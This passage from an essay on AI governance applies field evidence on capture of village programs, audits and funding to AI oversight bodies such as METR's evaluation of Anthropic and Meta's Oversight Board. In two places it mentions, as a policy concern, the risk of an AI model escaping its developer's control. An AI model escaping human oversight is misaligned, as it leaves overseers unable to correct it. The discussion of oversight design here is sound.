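A duty to reply places little burden on officials and is easy to evade. Officials in Laikipia, Kenya, avoided theirs by holding the public meeting without the observers, and American agencies often answer comments without changing the rule. A public reply is still useful to people with more power than the panel. If Amsterdam had been required to answer the Participation Council publicly in 2022, city councillors might have heard of the project while it was still easy to stop.

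A veto would have spared applicants the pilot and saved some of the roughly €500,000 that the city spent. But it would have left the existing process in place, because a veto over new systems gives a panel no power to fix those already in use. While developing the model, the city discovered that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and it went back to relying on them after the project ended. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the group had always considered the old process discriminatory.

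Greater authority also makes a body more worth capturing. A developer has much more reason to court a panel that can block a product than one it can ignore. Among the Afghan councils, elites influenced the choice of projects most where the council had the final say and the whole village had elected it. A panel with a veto therefore needs stricter membership rules than one that only advises.

The power to suspend suits AI better than a permanent veto, because some faults appear only in use. Smart Check seemed fair in testing but became biased in the pilot, in a direction nobody had predicted. A panel could let a pilot begin on the condition that it stop if the system wrongly flagged one group much more often than another. The panel would need access to the results. Suspension also has loopholes, as Detroit's emergency exception shows, and someone must decide when a suspension ends.

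A rule like Oakland's differs from all of these because the law requires approval before a system can go ahead. The agency has to make the case for the system, which waits if nobody acts. Under a veto, the system goes ahead if the panel is too busy or too poorly informed to object.

The wheat trial suggests that rules should state who decides, whatever power a panel has. Embezzlement was equally low whether the council or the customary leaders had sole charge, and higher where their roles were unclear. The comparison is loose because AI panels don't distribute food, but unclear roles also help a developer or agency that wants to choose the adviser most favorable to it. Oakland's commission can only advise, but its rules specify who recommends, who decides and who must provide the evidence.

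A body's authority is also worth less if the agency it oversees can take it away. Pandey and Saxena argue that this authority has to exist outside the agency before any consultation starts, preferably in law. Amsterdam's Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024. The city's account gives no reason, so there is no evidence that the council's opposition to Smart Check was the cause.

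## Who controls the money

Oakland's privacy commission has a clear role in law but no full-time staff to carry it out. Any oversight body depends on whoever funds it and whoever handles the money. Officials can keep some of the money, gatekeepers can steer it toward people they favor, and a funder who dislikes the body's work can withdraw funding.

### From Uganda's treasury to its schools

In the early 1990s Uganda's government funded a grant for primary schools, a fixed sum per pupil for nonwage costs such as books and chalk. The finance ministry released the money to the Ministry of Local Government, which wrote a check to each district. District officials passed the grant on to the schools, mostly as supplies. In *Local Capture*, Reinikka and Svensson (2004) surveyed 250 schools and compared the records at each stage.

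The ministries released nearly all of the money, and district records showed that it had arrived. But between 1991 and 1995 the schools received, on average, only 13 percent of what they were due, and most received nothing. By 1995 the average had risen to 22 percent.

The money therefore disappeared between the district office and the school. Reinikka and Svensson heard that officials spent much of it on politics, including higher allowances for councillors. They found no evidence that it had increased spending on other public services. Most parents and teachers did not know the grant existed, so officials could withhold it without causing protests. Withholding teachers' salaries would have been harder, because teachers knew what they were owed.

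Schools in richer communities received a larger share of their grants. Reinikka and Svensson argue that richer parents could better afford to find out what the government had released and to complain. The estimated effect of income shrinks by more than three-quarters after adjusting for changes that affected all schools over time, but remains statistically significant.

After the survey, the government began publishing its monthly transfers to districts in newspapers and required schools to post notices of what they received. *The Power of Information* (Reinikka and Svensson 2004) reports that the share of the grant lost to capture fell from 80 percent in 1995 to less than 20 percent in 2001. In another article, Reinikka and Svensson report that head teachers near a newspaper outlet knew more about the grant's rules and payment dates, and that their schools received more of the money. The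 newspaper campaign is therefore a likely cause of the improvement, though prosecutors had also charged some district education officers after the survey became public.

Zambia had two school grant programs in 2001. One gave every school the same fixed amount, and 10 percent of the money failed to reach schools. The other let district offices decide how much each school got, and 76 percent failed to reach them. Some of that 76 percent may have gone to legitimate district spending. But a school that is due a fixed amount can easily tell when it has been shortchanged, and Reinikka and Svensson note that Zambian school officials understood the fixed grant well.

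### Paying in instalments

A donor can rarely recover stolen money from a village leader, but it can hold some money back. In *The Risk of Resource Misappropriation in Community-Driven Development*, Platteau and Gaspart (2003) propose paying in two instalments and canceling the second if the donor detects fraud in the first.

Call the first payment F, the second S, and the donor's chance of detecting theft p. Suppose the leader plans to steal the whole second payment, since he will then have nothing left to lose. If he handles the first payment honestly, he ends up with S. If he steals the first payment too, he can expect F + (1 − p)S. He therefore prefers to be honest with the first payment when:

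pS > F

In an invented example, a donor pays a leader $2,000 and then $8,000, but withholds the second payment if it detects theft of the first, which it has a 90 percent chance of doing. A leader who is honest with the first payment ends up with $8,000, while one who steals it ends up with $2,800 on average. If the donor instead makes two payments of $5,000 and has a 50 percent chance of detecting theft, an honest leader gets $5,000 and a dishonest one averages $7,500. Even a donor that always detects theft has to make the first payment smaller than the second for honesty to bring the leader more money.

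Indonesia's Kecamatan Development Program had only a fifth of each grant left to withhold after the second payment. By this rule, the last payment was too small to deter a team that could steal all of the second. The program also relied on other deterrents, including public meetings and the prospect of another grant.

Instalments have a serious flaw, because the leader in the example still steals the $8,000. A donor that expected this would cancel the second payment, and the leader would then have no reason to be honest with the first. Adding more instalments does not help, because the same reasoning applies to each payment, from the last back to the first.

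Platteau and Gaspart escape this problem by assuming that villagers have a norm of fairness. Villagers will not accept a smaller share of the second payment than they got of the first, so the leader has to choose one share and keep to it. Suppose he can keep 40 percent of each payment, with a 20 percent chance that the donor notices after the first, or keep everything and run a greater risk. This table shows how much he can expect to take:

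| Payments | Chance of detecting total theft | Leader keeps 40% | Leader keeps everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000, then $8,000 | 90% | $3,360 | $2,800 |
| $5,000, then $5,000 | 90% | $3,600 | $5,500 |
| $2,000, then $8,000 | 50% | $3,360 | $6,000 |

The leader gains from restraint only in the first row, and even there keeps 40 percent. Platteau and Gaspart's own simulations give similar results, with villagers receiving between 31 and 75 percent of the money. So paying in instalments may limit theft by leaders but does not end it.

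The proposal also depends heavily on the fairness norm. Villagers have to be able to make the leader keep his promise after the donor's final payment, and villagers with that much power are already less vulnerable to capture. Platteau and Gaspart acknowledge that little can protect villagers without that power.

### Why donors' threats fail

Platteau and Gaspart describe a European charity that spent two years strengthening a village association in the Sahel before funding its projects. The association's founder, a schoolteacher and chief's son, then falsified accounts and inflated invoices, even though the charity paid him a comfortable salary. When the charity asked the association to punish him, members reelected him and fired the accountant who had helped expose the fraud. They reasoned that everyone had gained from the project and that a leader was entitled to more.

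Villagers also have a practical reason to keep quiet about theft, since canceling the second payment would hurt them as well as the leader. Donors therefore need their own ways of detecting theft. In one set of Platteau and Gaspart's simulations, making detection three times as effective raises the villagers' share from 37 to 55 percent. A donor that is worse at detecting theft should hold back more money for the second payment.

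Impatient donors want quick results, so they pay more at the start and have less to withhold. Competition between donors also weakens the threat to withhold money. A donor that cancels a project has to find another village to fund, which is harder if its rivals are already working in the well-run ones. The simulations vary impatience and the difficulty of moving money at the same time, so their results don't separate the two effects.

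Donors could warn one another about dishonest leaders, but few want to go first, because the public tends to treat a discovered theft as a failure by the charity that found it. A charity that stays silent can keep its contributors. Platteau and Gaspart suggest that governments and other large funders rate aid agencies on how they pay out and monitor money, and give agencies credit for reporting fraud.

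A government that is the only source of funds can move money more easily than competing donors can. But it must also want to find fraud. Uganda's treasury was the only source of the school grant, yet for years the government gave little attention to what happened after the checks reached the districts.

### Who chooses the recipients in Bangladesh and West Bengal

Whoever selects the recipients can influence what the money achieves, even if no one steals any of it. Bangladesh's Food-for-Education program gave food to poor families whose children attended primary school. The central government decided how much each community received, and community organizations chose the families. Galasso and Ravallion (2005) analyze this arrangement in *Decentralized targeting of an antipoverty program*.

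An earlier version of the study, *Distributional Outcomes of a Decentralized Welfare Program* (Galasso and Ravallion, 2000), reports that these organizations tended to target the poor better than the central government did, though results varied by village. West Bengal's councils had also done better than the officials above them.

*Decentralized Targeting of Agricultural Credit Programs*, by Maitra, Mitra and colleagues, describes a trial in 48 villages in West Bengal that tested whether it matters which local person recommends small farmers for subsidized loans. In half of the villages, chosen at random, a local trader recommended borrowers. In the other half, someone nominated by the elected village council did. Each recommended 30 farmers, and a lottery picked 10 of them to receive loan offers. Both the traders and the council nominees earned a commission of 75 percent of the interest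 borrowers paid, so both had a reason to choose people who would repay.

| | Trader chose | Council's nominee chose |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers who held a position in a local party | 0% | 17% |
| Recommended households with a member in the local party hierarchy | 6% | 11% |
| Loans not fully repaid on time | about 7% | 7% |
| Estimated effect of a loan offer on yearly farm profit | +28% | +4% |

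The council's nominees recommended more households with party ties, but this is weak evidence of political favoritism because such households were also slightly more common in the nominees' villages. Farmers under both arrangements borrowed more, planted more potatoes and repaid equally well, but only under traders was the gain in profits statistically distinguishable from zero.

Differences in who received the loans explain at most 10 to 15 percent of the gap in profits. Maitra and colleagues think most of the rest came from what the gatekeepers did afterward. Traders buy farmers' crops, so they gain when farmers produce more cheaply and may have given them useful business advice. The council's nominees had reputations to protect and may have pushed farmers to spend more on avoiding a failed harvest. The researchers cannot rule out other explanations, but paying traders and nominees the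 same commission did not make them act alike.

The same could be true of an organization that distributes an AI company's grants for public consultation. Its fee might depend only on completing projects on time, but if it hoped for more work from the company, it might avoid applicants who were likely to cause trouble. A conflict-of-interest rule that covered only the fee would not address this.

### What Indonesian households were owed

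The beneficiaries of Indonesia's subsidized rice program also had trouble getting what the government had promised. Eligible households were entitled to buy 15 kilograms a month at about a fifth of the market price. But village officials charged too much and sold much of the rice to other households, so eligible families received only about a third of the intended subsidy. Only 30 percent of them knew they were on the official list.

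For *Tangible Information and Citizen Empowerment*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018) worked with the government to mail identification cards to eligible households in 378 villages, chosen at random from 572. The cards stated that the household was eligible and how much rice it could buy. Eligible households in these villages received 26 percent more subsidy than those in the other villages, even though many of the cards never reached them. Ineligible households, including poor ones, received no less, so the extra rice seems to have come from what had been leaking out of the program.

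Printing the official price on the cards nearly doubled the gain. In some villages, officials also posted the list of beneficiaries and announced the program over mosque loudspeakers, and the gain there was twice as large as where households only got cards. Villagers there knew more about their rights and were more aware that their neighbors knew too, which may have made it easier to complain together.

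Banerjee and colleagues argue that the cards helped households bargain with village officials. Protests increased in villages that received cards. Printing the price led officials to provide more rice rather than charge less, which would be odd if they mainly feared inspectors enforcing the official price. Officials may still have taken the cards as a sign that the government was watching, but bargaining explains more of the results.

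The Ugandan and Indonesian results both support telling people exactly what they are due. Members of an AI panel could receive a copy of its budget, its payment dates and a list of the technical help they can request. With only a general promise of adequate support, they would have much weaker grounds for complaint if the organizer failed to provide it.

### How a new program moved other money in Ghana

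A participatory program can also change how people spend money it does not control. Baldwin, Karlan and colleagues (2022), in *How Political Insiders Lose Out When International Aid Underperforms*, studied a program run by the Hunger Project, an international charity, in eastern Ghana. The charity trained local leaders and helped communities build centers with clinics, rural banks and food stores. The researchers divided 194 villages into 97 groupings, invited some at random to join, and surveyed households before the program and five years later.

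In places that joined the program, supporters of the party that held the presidency for most of that time became more active in village affairs and gave less money and labor to other local projects. Their health, schooling, food supply and other measures of well-being were, on average, 0.43 standard deviations lower than they would have been without the program. Baldwin and colleagues found no clear change for everyone else.

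The researchers suggest that government supporters overestimated the program's benefits, so they shifted effort into it from projects that would have served them better. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the loss itself. The estimated drop in contributions, about 27 cedis per household, is only borderline significant and is larger than the 22 cedis that government supporters gave on average in comparison villages. It is therefore better evidence that contributions fell than of how much they fell.

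Local governments may have moved money too. They appear to have funded fewer projects in the sectors where the Hunger Project was active, such as health and water, and more in others, such as roads and electricity. Officials could sensibly have done this to avoid duplication, but it would have hurt residents if the charity's services were worse than the government's.

The Ghanaian results suggest that well-connected people don't always profit from a new program, and they also point to a risk for AI oversight. A community group that sends staff to a company's panel has less time for its own campaigns, and a regulator might put off its own work because the panel seems to cover the subject. If the panel achieves little, its participants could be worse off even though nobody captured it.

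### Meta's Oversight Board

To protect the villagers, the donor in a village program threatens to stop paying. When an AI company funds its own overseer, the same power lets the company punish criticism, so paying in instalments disciplines the overseer instead of the company.

Meta's Oversight Board is an attempt to avoid this problem. Meta, then called Facebook, created the board to review its decisions about which posts to remove, and the board began taking cases in 2020. It does not oversee the development of AI models, but it has ruled on AI-generated content, including fake nude images of two public figures in 2024. Meta must follow the board's decisions on individual posts but not its policy recommendations.

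Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust. It committed $130 million in 2019, which it expected to last about six years, and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take back what it has contributed, so it cannot immediately cut off salaries in response to a ruling it dislikes. Trustees approve the board's budget, and under the board's charter they can remove a member for misconduct but not for how the member decides a case.

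The trust gives less protection over the long run. Spending $130 million over six years comes to about $22 million a year. If investments earned 4 percent after inflation, paying for that indefinitely would take about $540 million, nearly twice what Meta had committed by 2022. The board therefore needs new money from time to time, and Meta is the most obvious source. In Platteau and Gaspart's terms, the next contribution is a second payment that Meta can withhold.

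This does not seem to have silenced the board, which publicly criticized Meta in April 2025 for rushing through changes to its rules on hateful content. But public criticism cannot show what the board chose not to investigate. The trust also did not protect the board from cuts. *The Washington Post* reported in April 2024 that the board was planning layoffs, which the trust's chair described as a way to concentrate on its most important work. More money would not have given the board a veto over the 2025 changes, because its mandate did not include one.

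A company can also close an oversight body that is not a separate legal entity. In 2019 Google announced an outside council on AI ethics, then dissolved it little more than a week later following protests over its membership. Closing Meta's board would be harder because the trust and the money in it would remain.

### Grants, endowments, levies and public budgets

Other ways of paying for an AI oversight body would give different people power over it:

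| Source of money | Who can make a threat | What they can threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly company grant | The company | To end the funding within a year |
| Fixed endowment | The founder, if the money will run out | To refuse a further contribution |
| Levy on firms | Firms acting together | To lobby for a lower levy or move abroad |
| Public budget | The government or legislature | To cut or redirect the budget |

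A yearly grant from a company gives a governance body the least protection. The company does not have to threaten to withdraw the money, because staff who want to keep their jobs can guess which findings would be unwelcome. Splitting the cost among a few companies helps only a little. If three developers funded a standards authority equally, any one of them could remove a third of its budget by leaving.

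An endowment large enough to support the body permanently would prevent the founder from threatening to cut off its funding. It would also remove the main financial check on the body's leaders, who could waste the money or favor their friends without fear of losing the next payment. The founder could still apply pressure in other ways, such as refusing to share information.

A compulsory levy prevents any single firm from withholding its share. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, raises its budget from fees on the firms it regulates. A levy works less well if one or two firms pay most of it, because the regulator would lose much of its income if they left the country. The government also has to pass the money on. If officials could decide each year how much of an AI levy the oversight body received, they would have the same kind of discretion as the district offices in Zambia.

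Public funding makes a governance body independent of companies but dependent on the government, which may want to use the systems the body reviews. A city department that pays for its own AI panel has much the same power over it as a company that funds a panel through a yearly grant. Funding from the legislature would be safer, particularly if the legislature set the budget for several years by a public formula.

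No trial has tested these arrangements on AI governance bodies, but a multiyear levy seems the best choice for a body that oversees several companies. For a body that oversees only one, a trust is more practical, provided the company must renew the funding well before it runs out. Either could pay in instalments, with an independent trustee releasing each payment once the body had published its accounts and completed the reviews it had promised, whatever those reviews concluded.

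## Outside audits and monitoring by the public

A team required to publish its accounts can still falsify them. In Indonesia's Kecamatan Development Program, a road team could bill for 100 truckloads of rock, buy 75 and keep the difference. The neighbors who approved its accounts would have had to count the trucks to notice. Olken used the program's roads in Java to compare government audits with getting more villagers to question the team.

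### Digging up the roads

Olken randomly divided 608 villages into six groups:

| | No extra participation | Invitations to meetings | Invitations and comment forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual 4% chance of an audit | 114 villages | 105 | 106 |
| Certain audit | 93 | 94 | 96 |

Villages that were certain to be audited knew that the government's audit agency would inspect their books and road and read out its findings at an open village meeting. To show that the threat was real, auditors visited one village in each audited subdistrict during construction.

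To estimate what each finished road had cost, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimeters square, at random points along it. They measured the sand, rock and gravel in each hole and used the road's length and width to estimate how much of each material the whole road contained. Surveyors collected local prices from suppliers and recent buyers, and asked workers what they had earned. Missing expenditures were the difference between the village's reported spending and this estimate.

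Some material is lost without any theft, for example when sand blows off a truck. To estimate this normal loss, Olken had four short test roads built and measured the materials before and after. After correcting for it, he found that about 24 percent of spending was missing on average. That average depends on how well the test roads represent the real ones, but the comparison between groups depends on this much less.

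Almost all of the gap came from inflated quantities rather than inflated prices. Anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, but few people can tell how much of it was used in a finished road.

### What the audits changed

Missing expenditures on the roads averaged 27.7 percent in villages with the usual chance of an audit and 19.2 percent in villages certain to be audited. Olken puts the effect at about 8 percentage points, but its exact size is uncertain. One method of comparing similar villages gives a reduction of only 4.8 points, which could be due to chance, though it gives 9 points when the total includes culverts and retaining walls.

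Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for a visit, so the prospect of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors told people to fix.

Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money went missing. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of villages, but most were procedural, such as a missing receipt or a supplier's bid that nobody had written down. They rarely had enough evidence for a prosecution. Their findings were still informative, because villages with better paperwork also had less money missing.

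Audits worked best where the village head faced reelection within two years. Olken estimates that missing expenditures fell to about 6 percent in those villages. The auditors could tell voters what they had found, though they could not punish a village head themselves.

The auditors did not check who had worked on the road, and jobs for officials' relatives increased. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project than in unaudited villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. These are large increases, since only 30 percent of all households had such work. Olken leans toward the view that officials replaced theft with favoritism, partly because their relatives tended to get the better-paid skilled jobs. But a project head worried about an audit might also have hired relatives because he trusted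 them to do the job properly.

An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the research network to which Olken belongs, puts the full cost at $500, including villagers' time and the economic cost of raising taxes. On that basis, each audit left a village $245 better off. The gain comes mainly from better roads, because Olken estimates that each dollar of stolen materials costs the village $3.41 in lost use.

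J-PAL adds that the audit agency was reputed to be corrupt. Its audits reduced theft anyway, but the trial covered only one round of projects. Olken warns that officials who see the same auditors year after year may learn to bribe them, and suggests rotating auditors. He also suspects that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the benefit for much less money.

### Wages, gravel and the free-rider problem

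Villagers in Java consider it rude to attend a meeting without a written invitation, and the village head normally decides who gets one. In the invitation groups, schools or neighborhood heads handed out 300 or 500 invitations before each accountability meeting, enough for about half of all households. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, and the number of attendees from outside the elite rose from 16 to 29.

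As in Kenya's ward meetings, higher turnout brought little influence. The typical meeting still had only about one speaker from outside the elite. People were somewhat more likely to raise a problem that suggested corruption, but only 3 percent of meetings led to serious action, such as demanding money back or replacing a supplier. Missing expenditures fell by 1.5 to 3 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

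Invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials. Since materials accounted for about two-thirds of spending on the roads and unskilled labor for only a fifth, the total amount missing hardly changed.

Olken attributes the difference to the free-rider problem, which arises when everyone gains from a task but each person would rather leave it to someone else. Suppose a team steals $500 worth of rock in a village of 2,500 adults. Olken estimates that the village would lose about $1,700 in use of the road, or 68 cents per adult. Few people would challenge the headman over 68 cents. But some teams persuaded people to work as volunteers and then billed the program for their wages. A laborer who discovered this at a meeting could demand the money for himself.

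Another possible explanation is that villagers knew more about wages than about gravel. Olken doubts this because their suspicions of corruption tended to match overpricing of materials but not missing wages. But their suspicions did not match missing quantities of materials either, which weakens his argument because nearly all of the theft was in quantities. Invitations did less to recover wages where more of the workers came from outside the village and so could not attend. This fits the free-rider explanation, but Olken did not randomize where workers came from. Both explanations may be partly right.

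Villagers rated the project anonymously on the comment forms and dropped them in a sealed box. A member of the research team then read a summary at the meeting. Villagers returned about 140 completed forms each time, and serious action became slightly more common. Olken suggests that villagers learned from the summaries how many of their neighbors shared their doubts, which made it safer to side with someone who challenged the project team.

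When schoolchildren took the forms home, missing expenditures fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the method. When neighborhood heads handed them out, missing expenditures did not fall, even though the completed forms were more favorable to the project. The heads had apparently given them to people who were likely to approve. Choosing respondents this way is capture of the monitoring itself. Without the school groups for comparison, the favorable forms would have looked like evidence of a well-run project.

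### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Olken expected citizens to be better at monitoring services that benefit them individually, such as medical care. Björkman and Svensson had tested this in the Ugandan trial of meetings between residents and clinic staff, reported in *Power to the People* (2009). The trial covered 50 rural communities, each with its own clinic. In a randomly chosen half, residents and staff received a report card on the clinic and agreed on improvements and on how residents would check them. A year later, the clinics in these communities were treating about 20 percent more outpatients than the others, and deaths among children under five were a third lower.

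About a decade later, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson tested a similar program on a much larger scale, with 376 clinics and more than 14,000 households. *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* reports modest improvements in the quality of treatment and in patients' satisfaction, but no effect on how many people used the clinics or on child mortality. The researchers also tested the program's two main parts separately, giving residents information and bringing them together with staff, and neither produced the earlier gains in health.

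The larger trial deserves more weight, since a one-third drop in deaths is hard to estimate precisely with 50 clinics. But child mortality in Uganda had fallen considerably between the two trials, so the second program had less room to reduce it.

Raffler and colleagues also found no evidence that residents' monitoring had caused the improvement in treatment. Staff may simply have worked harder because an outside organization was watching them, much as Indonesian road teams stole less when they expected an auditor. A sick child gives a parent a strong personal reason to complain, so the free-rider problem can't fully explain why residents didn't put more pressure on the clinics. Many patients can't judge whether a nurse gave the right treatment, and in a village with one clinic they have to go back to the same nurse.

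### Watching over water and forests in six countries

Citizen monitoring of shared forests and water supplies has had modest benefits, although these should be even harder for citizens to monitor because one person's vigilance benefits everyone. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough and colleagues, 2021) reports on coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. Researchers compared 400 communities where governments or charities introduced regular monitoring with 347 others. Most of the 400 took up the monitoring. On average, people in the 400 communities used somewhat less of the shared resource, knew more about its condition and were more satisfied with how the community managed it.

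The results varied between countries, and the clearest finding comes from combining them. In Peru, for example, community members received satellite alerts about forest clearing, and training and pay for patrols. Communities with patrols lost about 8 fewer hectares of forest in the first year, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

These programs gave particular people the job of checking, told them what to look for and had them report back, whereas the Javanese invitations only gave people a chance to attend. Assigning the job reduces the free-rider problem because the monitor has a duty, and sometimes a wage, that other residents do not.

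Monitoring by citizens has mostly worked when it was someone's job or when people could recover their own money, as they could with Uganda's school grants once newspapers printed the amounts. Citizens also need a reporting channel that the people they monitor do not control. The second clinic trial shows that information and a personal stake are not always enough.

AI causes both kinds of harm. A welfare applicant wrongly flagged by an algorithm, like the laborer with missing wages, has a strong reason to contest the decision if someone tells her about it. The risk that a powerful new model escapes its developer's control is more like the missing gravel, because everyone shares the risk and hardly anyone can inspect it. For such risks, public meetings are a poor substitute for professional auditors with access to the system.

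### New York's task force

In 2018 New York City created the Automated Decision Systems Task Force to recommend how the city should oversee its agencies' algorithms. An earlier version of the law, by the city council member James Vacca, would have required agencies to publish their source code and let people test the systems with their own data. The version that passed set up the task force instead, and did not require agencies to disclose proprietary information or anything that might interfere with law enforcement.

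Officials from the mayor's administration chaired the task force, and its other members included academics and civil society advocates. In April 2019, nearly a year after the mayor announced the members, two of the academics, Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, told the city council that the task force had not been given information about the systems the city was using. Members never received a full list of those systems. The final report, in November 2019, made general recommendations, such as creating a central office to guide agencies, but did not assess particular systems.

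Several members of the task force could have examined an algorithm competently, but the main problem was that the city controlled the information and the law gave members no way to demand it. Some of the city's security concerns may have been legitimate, and nobody has shown that officials were hiding particular abuses, so the case is better evidence of insider control than of capture. But a list of systems with a sentence on what each one did would have revealed few secrets. In 2022 the city began requiring agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, and such reports would have given the task force a place to start.

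### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has had much better access. Anthropic said in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish their conclusions.

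Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news report on the resulting assessment, describes how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free.

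METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had made redactions and say which findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

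The redactions gave Anthropic some of the influence that neighborhood heads had over the comment forms, because the company decided which evidence reached the public. Villagers at the Javanese meetings could not tell that someone had filtered the comments. METR's readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

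Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

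Gyges is right about the lack of authority, but METR's published work does not look like that of a captured evaluator. In May, METR (2026) wrote of a February risk report from Anthropic, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticized the report's reasoning and its use of a staff survey. A few months later, Anthropic gave METR more access.

METR also disagreed with part of the company's next risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after the review appeared, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on expected models and progress rather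 than on observations of current models. The timing does not prove that METR's review caused the announcement.

These examples show that METR will criticize Anthropic in public, but not how METR would act if a harsh finding put its access at risk, or what Anthropic would do if METR's findings threatened a major product.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

In many industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial that studied this problem with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state required plants to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

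The researchers and the state regulator chose about half of the plants at random and changed how they were audited. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The trial tested the changes as a package, so it does not show whether the assignment, the payment or the rechecking mattered most.

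AI companies are about to hire auditors under the older system. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, and in December they agreed on dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its safety controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, but no deadline requires the auditors to complete any work.

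This table compares the new auditors with those in Java and with METR:

| | Java road audits | METR at Anthropic | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The government | Anthropic | Each company |
| Who pays | The development program | METR, with free AI use from Anthropic | Presumably each company |
| Who can end the work | The government | Anthropic or METR | Presumably each company |
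| What the auditor may see | The accounts and the road | Extensive internal data | No rule in the December deadlines |
| What the public may learn | Findings, read out at a village meeting | Conclusions and unredacted evidence | No rule in the December deadlines |

*I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors too. Without them, a company that wanted a favorable report could hire the least demanding auditor, and auditors who do the work properly could lose business. Nothing in the December deadlines would prevent this.

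The Gujarat trial suggests that the government should instead assign auditors by lottery from an approved list and pay them from a fee on all six companies. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second technician could measure the same chimney, but a second team could repeat some of an auditor's tests. There may also be too few qualified evaluators for a lottery to work well. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially, but Anthropic itself decides whether they meet that standard.

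In the meantime, AI companies could make committees of independent directors responsible for hiring their safety auditors. American law already does this for listed companies' financial auditors, so that the executives under scrutiny cannot easily dismiss them. But the directors would still represent the company's owners, who may also prefer the public not to hear about a risk.

### What the public may read

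Financial auditors can keep a company's records private because they apply published accounting standards, so investors know roughly what a clean report means. AI safety has no equivalent standards yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to verify. Cotra thinks the field can't develop good standards if it has to rely on judgments whose basis other researchers can't examine. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

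That is a good reason to publish more than a verdict, but Anthropic's concern about helping competitors remains. Revealing exactly how a company had sped up its research might increase the risk that the audit was meant to reduce. Year-old details of staffing or computing power would probably do less harm, so some evidence could become public after a delay.

Someone with legal authority could also read what the public cannot. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that lawmakers ask for METR's full report. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Lawmakers would need technical staff to interpret the evidence, and a leak could help rival developers, but Congress, unlike METR, does not need Anthropic's permission to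 continue investigating.

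## How far village evidence applies to AI bodies

Audits that were certain to happen reduced theft from road projects in Java, but an AI developer is very different from a Javanese road team. Anyone applying the village results to an AI body has to work out why a rule worked in the villages and whether the same reasons hold for that body. Skipping this step can do serious harm, as Zimbabwe's government discovered after it introduced a new HIV treatment nationwide in 2015.

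Williams (2017), in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation*, describes a treatment that many patients in Zimbabwe soon stopped taking. Randomized trials had shown that it was better than the old treatment, and the World Health Organization recommended it throughout sub-Saharan Africa. But one of its drugs can cause hallucinations and suicidal thoughts in people with a genetic variant that is rare worldwide and common in Zimbabwe. Zimbabwean scientists had already identified the variant and its interaction with the drug, yet the government relied on good evidence from elsewhere without combining it with this local knowledge.

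### Checking a result step by step

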